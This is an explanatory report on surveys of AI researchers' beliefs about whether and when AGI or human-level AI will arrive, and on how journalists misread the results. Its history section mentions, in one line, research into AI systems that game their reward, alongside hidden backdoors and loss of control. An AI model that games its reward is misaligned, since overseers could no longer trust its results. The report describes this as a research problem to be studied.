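# What AI-ethics and AI-safety researchers believe about whether and when AGI can be built

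## Who are the two communities, and what might they disagree about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and they disagree about whether anyone can build it, whether today's methods lead to it, and when it might arrive.

The AI-ethics and AI-safety communities both worry about the harms of AI, but they have a reputation for holding opposite views on whether and when AGI can be built. The AI-ethics community studies harms that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Its members supposedly think AGI is a myth. The AI-safety community studies how to keep advanced AI under control and aligned with human intentions. Many of its members worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future,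 and they supposedly think AGI is near. Surveys and published statements can test whether this reputation is accurate.

### What each community studies

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. For ethics, they took the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences, AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), both of which began in 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an older collection of safety papers with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

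Much safety work never appears at conferences. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers describe posting results as preprints, or on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, because peer review takes months and the field changes within weeks. Beliefs about AGI contribute to this, since someone who expects AGI within a few years has little patience for a slow review process.

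The two sets of papers differ in vocabulary. Ethics papers discuss injustice, racial disparity, facial recognition and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, while safety papers discuss catastrophic risk, hidden "backdoors" in models, and systems that fail in situations unlike their training data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found both fields working on opaque models, bad benchmarks and weak governance, but only safety papers tried to imagine the world after AGI arrives. That difference is suggestive, but what researchers write about is not the same as what they believe. A researcher who audits a hiring algorithm, for example, has no reason to include an opinion about AGI in the paper.

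The boundary between the two communities is also disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the view that a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, which would include most of AI ethics. They argue that this view fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Any figure for "AI-safety researchers" therefore depends on how the field was defined.

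### How they came apart

The safety community grew up largely outside universities. Transformer traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a machine that pursues paperclips regardless of the harm. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a technical agenda of five problems, including systems that game their reward and systems too complex for people to supervise. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) also points to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money and effort. It lists AI forecasting as one of the community's four core activities, along with research, prize competitions, and forums and career advice.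 Safety researchers therefore often publish estimates of when AGI will arrive.

AI ethics grew out of different fields from AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Where safety researchers tend to see a badly specified objective, ethics researchers tend to see a system that reproduces old inequalities, and they ask whose values it serves.

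Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley chaired the "AI Ethics & Safety" chapter of a March 2025 report by a scholarly society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). They explain the split mainly by willingness to speculate, which the chapter says "has historically been a major wedge" between the groups. AI research had gone through several "winters", when funding and respect dried up after researchers promised too much. Many people in machine learning stopped calling their own work "artificial intelligence". Academics learned to keep quiet about the distant future, and philosophers such as Bostrom took over the subject. So when AI came into wide use and concern about it grew, people who extrapolated into the future clashed with academic habit, while people who worried about immediate harms found somewhat more support,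 and conferences to publish in.

Some in the ethics community also disliked talk of the future because they suspected companies of playing up extreme outcomes to make their products look important and to draw attention away from harms already happening. Conitzer and Russell are not fully persuaded, since announcing that your technology may end humanity is an odd way to market it, but they grant that immediate harms deserve attention.

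Academics were never completely silent about human-level AI. The president of AAAI commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, including machines that match or surpass human abilities, and its chairs presented their findings in 2009. Still, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered this sort of work "very fringe".

In August 2022, Vox published an article about the split, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022). The split became an open quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but many who worked on AI policy objected strongly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about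 AI* (2023) describes the episode as a sign of a budding conflict over identity, in which the details of the letter mattered less than which side people were on. Almost all the critics complained that the letter neglected the harms AI was already doing, according to Johnson's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*.

The two communities mostly ignore each other. Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. This is limited evidence of separation, because 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields, and the study leaves out preprints, where much safety research appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers, using a language model to score each one and checking 272 of the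 scores by hand. In 95.4% of papers, the writers neither took up the other field's arguments nor tried to join the two sets of concerns. Only 32 papers contained open attacks, but these were about four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%).

Conitzer and Russell call it misleading to say that one group focuses on present harms and the other on future harms. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety problem today, and building an AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical. They also point out that both communities have long campaigned against autonomous weapons. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new organization, held its first conference in February 2025, with 700 people attending.

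The AAAI panel also surveyed the society's wider community, and 55.63% of those who answered wanted the two groups to coordinate better instead of working in isolation. The survey drew 475 respondents, two-thirds of them academics and about a fifth of them students. Only about 160 seem to have answered this question, since the percentages in the chapter fit a total of that size and 89 out of 160 gives 55.63%. They were general AI researchers with enough interest in ethics and safety to choose the topic. Their answers are evidence of how outsiders and researchers in neighbouring fields see the split, but weak evidence of what members of either community want.

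### Beliefs that people run together

Two quotations illustrate the popular contrast between the communities. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote in 2025 that "the mythology around AGI masks the shallowness of today's AI models". On the safety side, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described to Transformer the kind of person "who thinks AGI is going to take off in the next two years" and so sees no time to write papers.

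Neither remark quite fits the reputation. The institute was criticizing a story about current models, which doesn't require believing that AGI is impossible. Hilton was describing a state of mind rather than making a forecast. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider it an oversimplification to call ethics researchers "AI capability deniers" or to say that everyone in safety puts the far future first.

Much of the confusion comes from treating at least five different claims as one:

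- AGI is a coherent concept, definite enough to argue about.
- AGI is possible: someone could build it, by some method, at some date.
- Current methods will reach it, given more computing power, more data and larger models.
- AGI is inevitable, whatever companies, governments or voters decide.
- AGI will come by a given year.

Anyone who expects AGI by a certain date, thinks it is inevitable, or thinks current methods could produce it must also believe that AGI is possible. But someone can believe AGI is possible without holding any view on whether, when or how it will be built.

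The question of whether AGI is a coherent concept gets overlooked. The AI Now Institute complains of a general lack of clarity about what AGI means, and cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined it as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Someone who thinks the term is empty can't sensibly answer a survey question about when AGI will arrive. They may skip it or write "never", and those two responses look quite different in a table of results. Johnson finds an underlying philosophical disagreement between functionalists and constructivists. Functionalists judge a system by what it does, so they count a machine that performs like a human as intelligent. Constructivists think that knowledge and meaning grow out of experience and social life, so they treat a high test score as much weaker evidence of intelligence. Johnson associates functionalism with AI safety and constructivism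 with AI ethics, but adds that a person can use both.

Doubts about current methods are the ones people most often mistake for doubts about AGI itself. Johnson cites, as an argument against AGI worries, Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun's remark that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence. Read literally, the remark rules out only one way of building AGI. Similarly, in the AAAI report, about three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, but the chapter on robots and other embodied AI reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to agents with human-level performance.

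The supposed opponents may disagree less than they seem to about whether AGI is inevitable. The AI Now Institute objects to the idea that if one company doesn't achieve AGI, another will, because it gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The people who signed the pause letter thought the dangers were serious, but their request, like AI Now's objection, implies that the outcome isn't fixed, since asking laboratories to stop makes sense only if they can.

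A person's timeline is usually the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have been built. Two people can agree on 2050 even if one sees a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and the other sees almost none, and the first then has much more reason to worry now.

Suppose a survey reaches Ines, an invented researcher who tests hiring software for bias. She finds the term AGI vague at the edges but usable, and thinks a machine could in principle do whatever a brain does. She doubts that bigger language models will lead to AGI, and she thinks governments could stop its development if they wanted to. When pressed for the year AGI will arrive, she says 2055. She is a sceptic about scaling but believes AGI is possible, so a journalist could put her in either camp by choosing which answer to print. Her answers don't depend on her job, and a colleague who works on controlling advanced AI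 could give the same five.

None of this shows whether Ines wants AGI. Someone can expect AGI soon and be horrified, or long for it and expect to die before it comes. People who answer "no" when a survey asks whether companies should pursue AGI disapprove of the pursuit, but they could expect AGI at any date. The AI Now Institute charges that people who fear AGI have sped up the industry as much as people who promote it, since both describe AI as immensely powerful. That may or may not be true, but it is a claim about the belief's effects and doesn't show whether the belief is correct.

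### How to read a survey on AGI

A survey's sample matters because ethics and safety researchers are small minorities among AI researchers, so a poll of AI researchers in general can't be read as a poll of either group. The response rate matters too, because people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. The Pew Research Center invited more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public to answer questions about the future of ethical AI, and 602 replied, at most about 6%. Pew warned that the results represented only those who had replied.

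The wording of the question can change the answer by decades. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) defined "human-level AI" in its interviews as a system that could do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. A person might reasonably give a much earlier year for a system that does most office work about as well as an average employee.

Surveys usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order. If five people say 2030, 2035, 2045, 2100 and "never", the median is 2045. The median is a better summary than the average, which can't be calculated when one answer is "never". But the median doesn't show that one of the five expects AGI within a few years and another expects it never to be built.

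Finally, when people answered matters more than when their answers were published, which can be a year or more later. AAAI did its work between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in the middle of that period. Someone who replied in 2023 was therefore judging very different systems from someone who replied in 2026.

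## When do AI researchers in general expect human-level AI?

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has asked AI researchers several times, in almost the same words, when they expect human-level AI. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whatever they work on, so the answers describe the field as a whole rather than AI-ethics or AI-safety researchers in particular. In October 2023, the pooled answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That year depends a good deal on how AI Impacts asked the question and combined the answers. For a nearly equivalent question in the same survey, the year was 2116.

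### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) targeted everyone who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The organisers found 20,066 email addresses, about 1,600 of which did not work. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15% of those with a working address. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which ran from June to August of that year, covered only NeurIPS and ICML and drew 738 respondents.

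The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks that inherently call for a human, such as serving on a jury, to consider what would be feasible rather than what companies would adopt, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. HLMI is a higher bar than AGI because it covers every task, including physical ones, whereas AGI covers only most cognitive tasks, and because it requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. So someone could consistently expect AGI in 2035 and HLMI in 2060.

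Other respondents got a question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which came out in a journal in October 2025, two years after the last of these answers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the years in which the pooled forecasts reached a 10% and a 50% chance:

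| Pooled forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and then by thirteen years in the about fourteen months before the 2023 survey. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which came out between the last two surveys, though the answers can't confirm it. The wider choice of venues in 2023 doesn't explain the jump, because authors from NeurIPS and ICML gave almost exactly the same date as everyone else.

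Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of them in both years, including folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. On average, the expected date moved one year earlier, though for eleven tasks it moved later. The difference is a little odd if researchers' forecasts for human-level AI depend on when they expect the steps towards it.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, wrote in the organization's *FAQ* of October 2025 that she had run the survey again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon", so the figures here date from before the first reasoning models. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI. That result doesn't show when they expect AGI.

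### How separate answers become one date

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of two versions of its question about when HLMI would be feasible. In the fixed-years version, respondents gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities version, they gave the number of years until they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

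The next step is to turn each person's three points into a curve that starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, one for the curve's shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, and F(t) is the height of the curve at time t, a computer looks for the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

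(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Once everyone has a curve, it no longer matters which version of the question they answered. For each calendar year, the researchers average the heights of all the curves. These averages form a new curve, and the date people quote is the year it crosses 50%.

Suppose three invented people answer in 2023. Amara gets the fixed-probabilities version and says 10% within 2 years, 50% within 8 and 90% within 20. Bruno and Chiara get the fixed-years version. Bruno says 5% within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 36% within 40, while Chiara says 2%, 6% and 15%. Amara never gave a probability for 2033 or 2063, but her fitted curve supplies one:

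| Chance of HLMI | By 2033 | By 2043 | By 2063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| Bruno | 5% | 15% | 36% |
| Chiara | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Average | 23% | 37% | 50% |

The pooled forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2063, but Amara is almost certain it will exist by then, Bruno thinks it probably won't, and Chiara thinks it very unlikely. Amara's own forecast reaches 50% in 2031, Bruno's in about 2078, and Chiara's some time in the 2140s. Three people who agreed with each other and each answered 23%, 37% and 50% would produce exactly the same average.

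The published graphs can make researchers seem to agree more than they do. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues draw around their average curve shows how precisely they know the average. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, Adamczewski (2024) reports that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

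The researchers average the probabilities that respondents give for each year, so a person who answers "never" counts as 0% in every year. Averaging the years instead would fail because of these answers. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years, so a single such answer among a thousand respondents would push the average date back by 100,000 years.

Adamczewski tested whether other choices would have changed the result. Gamma curves can fit badly, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Yet more flexible curves barely changed the pooled forecast. Taking the middle curve instead of the average also left the 50% date for HLMI about where it was, although the forecast became more confident, with lower chances in the early years and higher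 ones later. (In the invented example the middle person is Bruno, so the date would move from 2063 to about 2078. With three people, a lot hangs on one of them.)

The version of the question affected the forecast far more than the statistics did. People asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years from 2023, or 2040, while people asked for probabilities put it at 34 years, or 2057. The survey assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs. The 2047 date combines both groups' answers, and Grace and colleagues don't know which version gives the more accurate forecast.

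### Researchers who think HLMI is far off

AI researchers' raw answers in 2023, before any curve-fitting, varied widely. Adamczewski reports that the median chance they gave of HLMI within 40 years (by 2063) was 50%, but at least 15% of respondents put it at 10% or lower, and at least 15% put it at 95% or higher.

Respondents were much more doubtful about the full automation of labour. The median chance they gave it within 50 years was 10%, and at least 15% of them gave it no chance. When Adamczewski plotted the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100, he found opinion "extremely polarised", with one large cluster of people near 0% and another near 100%, a split that never appeared in the curves for HLMI.

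Someone who gives HLMI a 5% chance by 2063 may believe that nobody can ever build it, or may expect it in the next century. AI Impacts didn't ask whether HLMI was possible, so these percentages can't separate the two views. Answers of "never" are better evidence. In the fixed-probabilities version, 875 people said how many years it would take for HLMI to reach each probability. Each "never" counts as 100,000,000 years, so a single one adds more than 114,000 years to the average. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the average was about 1,310 years, far too low to include even one "never". For a 90% chance, it was about 457,000 years, which is what four would produce.

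So hardly anyone in that half of the sample said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. At least 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, so few can have skipped this one because they found the idea meaningless. In 2023, then, very few AI researchers believed that human-level AI would never come, but many believed it was at least forty years away.

The researchers seem not to have known how much their forecasts differed. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

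Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a gap in the same direction. Neither respondents' years in the field nor their number of citations had a significant effect on the date they expected.

### Seventy years between two similar questions

In 2023 the respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. But a job is more or less a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. HLMI should therefore arrive at the same time as full automation, or slightly after it if some tasks belong to no job.

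Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and random groups of this size (1,714 and 774 people) don't differ by seventy years in what they believe, so the difference must come from the questions.

There are several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about full automation may have allowed for wars or collapses. The January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al.) also suggests that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or respondents may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

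The preceding questions also differed. Researchers who were asked about full automation first had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common choice was computing and mathematical jobs, so many of them had just imagined work like their own being automated last. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably led them to give a later date for all jobs than they would have given if asked about "every task" without those earlier questions.

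Grace and colleagues say they don't know which explanation is right. An expected disruption seems too weak to explain most of the gap, since respondents would have to foresee one that set AI back by decades. The lead-up and the mental picture of physical work look more plausible, but testing them would require asking the questions again in a different order.

The same problem shows up on a smaller scale. Respondents put the 50% date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. They put HLMI 24 years away. Taken together, the forecasts have machines doing every task three years before they can do this one. (Mathematics has since moved much faster than either forecast.)

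Answers to another question in the survey favour the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then projected the same pace forward. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is only loose support, because nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

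The gap shows that most of these researchers did not have a settled date in mind. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. The others seem to have worked out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. These beliefs still carry some information, since answers to the same question stay fairly stable from one survey to the next, and a real change such as the one in 2023 shows up in both dates. But they are too loosely held to support a claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047.

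Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey results and found seven that gave a date for human-level performance. Six gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and one also gave the date for full automation. He proposes pooling the answers to both questions with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. In that pooled forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Pooling at least stops writers from picking the date they prefer, though 2073 combines the answers to two different questions and doesn't answer either one.

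### The dispute over framing

In early 2024, two of the invited researchers explained their objections to the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected in particular to being told to assume that HLMI would one day exist, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He argued that once people accept that assumption, almost any result can be made to sound alarming.

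Dietterich is right about the instruction, but it applies to the questions about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity. The questions about timing had no such assumption, and some respondents answered 0% or "never". So his objection applies much more to the survey's extinction figures than to its dates.

A milder version of the complaint does apply to the dates. Asking how many years it will take to become 90% confident of HLMI suggests that it will arrive, and a sceptic has to type a word into a box meant for a number. Asking for the chance of HLMI within 40 years doesn't suggest this, since 0% is as easy to enter as 100%. The first question also produced earlier dates, which fits Dietterich's worry but doesn't prove it, because people may handle years and probabilities differently.

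Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism, and that it left unclear what the imagined AI could do and when. He also feared that such talk distracts from more urgent problems that AI is already causing. The AI-ethics community made a similar complaint about the pause letter, but van Erven works in mainstream machine learning. His charge of vagueness is fair for the extinction questions but less so for the timing questions, because their definition of HLMI is demanding but reasonably clear.

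Other critics suspected that funding had shaped the questions, because AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, the movement that helped to build the AI-safety community. Grace replied that she has written at length about the arguments against AI wiping out humanity, and that her colleagues' beliefs are "more all over the place than people think". In the FAQ she added that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to respondents, who could each claim $50, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. She wrote that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce some.

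Grace's main defence of the question was that people had said for years that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the way to check was to ask a large number of people in the field. She also pointed out that half the respondents had answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up, even as an example.

Dietterich also doubted that survey respondents do any careful analysis, and he wanted funding for research on each risk instead. Grace largely concedes the point about reliability. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and lists the experts' inconsistency first among the survey's weaknesses. But she replies that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that guesses from thousands of informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. That is a good reason to run the survey, but it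 doesn't make the 2047 forecast more reliable.

### Did the people who answered differ from those who didn't?

Only 15% of the invited researchers responded, so the results could be badly skewed if people who expect HLMI soon were more willing to reply. That response rate is not unusual for a survey this large. Grace and colleagues cite an older analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but which suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation also gave few details, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

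To test for bias, the researchers looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Most of these differences had no significant link with people's answers about HLMI. The exception for timing is Asia, where researchers were underrepresented and would probably have given earlier dates, so a balanced sample might have put HLMI slightly before 2047. Critics who suspected the survey was alarmist would expect a balanced sample to give a later date.

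Grace accepts that AI-safety researchers are probably more likely to respond than others. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the safety community's share of the sample. She also found that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that the extinction figure wasn't produced by people with a strong interest in the subject, but she reports no similar check for the forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

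The test is limited because public records show where people work and how often others cite them, but not what they think about AGI. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to explain why, but only twelve of the tens of thousands invited did so. Two of them said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have, including drawing attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve responses are very little evidence, but one would expect this kind of objection from the AI-ethics community. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained that AI Impacts had left that community's main conferences off its list.

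## Does doubting that scaling will produce AGI mean doubting AGI?

In a survey AAAI published in March 2025, 76% of the people who answered thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. (Scaling means building larger models with more computing power and data, using broadly the same techniques.) The question was only about this method, whereas AI Impacts asked when human-level AI would arrive by any method. The AAAI result therefore doesn't support the claim, made by some journalists, that most AI researchers think AGI itself is unrealistic. A researcher can expect scaling to fail and still expect AGI within their lifetime, and several prominent critics of scaling recommend another way to build it.

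### Who answered, and which questions

AAAI, like AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers in general. Two-thirds of its 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half (53%) were in North America. AAAI gave no response rate when it introduced the results.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. According to *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, 36% answered those on whether AI's public image matches reality. News reports on the AGI results omit how many people answered the AGI questions, and rounded percentages aren't enough to calculate the number. If AGI was about as popular as the other topics, between 150 and 260 people answered, and the 76% amounts to between 110 and 200 researchers.

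The small number of respondents is probably less of a problem than the fact that they chose which questions to answer. Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, which is roughly what you would expect from people who chose that topic. Brooks's chapter includes a warning about this kind of bias. For AGI, it's hard to guess which way the bias runs, because the subject attracts both enthusiasts and people who are tired of hearing about it.

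The other published answers on AGI are about what researchers want. When AAAI asked about priorities, 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. In a forum post, Teun van der Weij took this as a sign of "a significant lack of consensus on AGI as the primary goal". That seems right, but people can give a goal low priority either because they think it is dangerous or because they think it is impossible.

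In the survey, 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms exist. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), this majority included people who thought nobody could enforce a halt, and who may not have wanted the research to continue. Also, 82% thought that if private companies develop AGI, it should be under public control. A respondent could give these answers whether they expected AGI next year or were sure it would never exist.

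### How journalists changed the question

The clearest misreport of the survey came out in the same month. In the headline of *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, Ticong (2025) reported that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". Ticong then specified that researchers thought the goal unrealistic with existing technology based on transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models. But by the end of the article, Ticong had dropped this qualification and was warning investors about what would happen "if AGI proves to be an unrealistic goal as the AI researchers claim", which the researchers had not claimed.

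Live Science's headline, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, does separate the method from the goal, since AI might still reach human-level intelligence another way. But "dead end" is much stronger than "unlikely". Someone who gives scaling a one-in-five chance of producing AGI would call success unlikely, but would be foolish to call scaling a dead end. The scientists also didn't all agree, since 24% of those who answered did not call success unlikely.

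Live Science also changed what the researchers had doubted, from scaling up current approaches to scaling up large language models, and so did the headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. AAAI's question covered all current approaches, which in early 2025 also included image and video models, and robots that learn by trial and error. A researcher could reasonably doubt that language models alone would reach AGI while expecting some larger combination of these approaches to get there.

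Most of the coverage attributed the result to all 475 respondents. TechSpot did too, but it paraphrased the question more accurately than most, describing it as being about adding computing power and data to current models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* also used the full number and called the respondents a panel of hundreds. The panel was a group of 24 people who wrote the report, and the survey was separate. An AFP article in Fortune (2025) kept AAAI's wording about scaling up current approaches, but it overreached by treating the answers of a few hundred volunteers as a sign that most academics in the field were sceptical.

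The panel summed up the AGI answers much more mildly than the headlines did. Gizmodo quotes it as saying that the responses showed "a cautious yet forward-moving approach", with researchers preferring responsible development to a race. This suggests that the researchers did not think AGI was a fantasy. The contributors to the AGI chapter were not obvious sceptics either. One of them, Peter Norvig of Google, had argued in 2023 with Blaise Agüera y Arcas that language models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

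### What counts as a current approach?

Even when quoted exactly, the question is hard to interpret because "current approaches" has no fixed meaning. Its most natural meaning changed when the first reasoning models came out, midway through AAAI's work on the report. Some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots that reply at once, and others of models that work on a problem for several minutes before answering.

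The panel knew about reasoning models. Its chapter on reasoning lists them as ongoing research into making language models' reasoning more reliable, alongside systems that combine neural networks with formal logic. According to The Decoder, the panel thought AI still had basic shortcomings despite these advances. It struggled to plan far ahead, couldn't keep learning after training, and had no structured memory of past events like a person's.

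The survey's respondents may have been less up to date than the panel. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag "about a year or two behind the technology". If that is right, many respondents were judging the models of 2023. The survey also came early. According to Live Science, some respondents cited the absence of GPT-5, then only a rumour, as a sign of stagnation. OpenAI released it a few months later.

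A reasoning model can be counted as scaled-up current technology or as the product of a new method, depending on which part of its development one considers. Developers start with a large network that has learned to predict text, and until 2024 they mostly scaled this first stage. They then have the model attempt many problems with checkable answers, and adjust it to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The finished model also uses more computing power on each query than an ordinary chatbot. This looks like scaling, because the network is of the same kind as before and the improvement takes a lot of computing power. But the second stage of training is more than an enlargement of the first, so a sceptic could fairly call it a new method. It is plainly a current method by now, so a sceptic answering the same question today would be rejecting more than one who answered in 2024.

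The success of agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, could count for or against scaling. The paper *Position* (2026) presents agentic systems as a foreseeable pathway to AGI and contrasts them with "monolithic scaling", the enlargement of a single model. It accepts that scaling works but argues that the gains are shrinking and that agents could get past this bottleneck. Kautz made a related prediction about reliability, expecting teams of agents that check each other's facts to replace individual agents. Yet a language model usually decides what an agent does next, and a better model makes a better agent. The contrast *Position* draws between agents and scaling therefore depends mostly on how it defines its terms.

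Another result from the survey has the same problem. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit facts and rules, as a proof checker does. The other 38.2% put the minimum at a quarter or less. But language models already use calculators and databases as tools, as AAAI's own chapter on factual accuracy mentions. It isn't obvious whether a model that uses a calculator counts as partly symbolic, let alone how to tell whether half of its techniques are symbolic.

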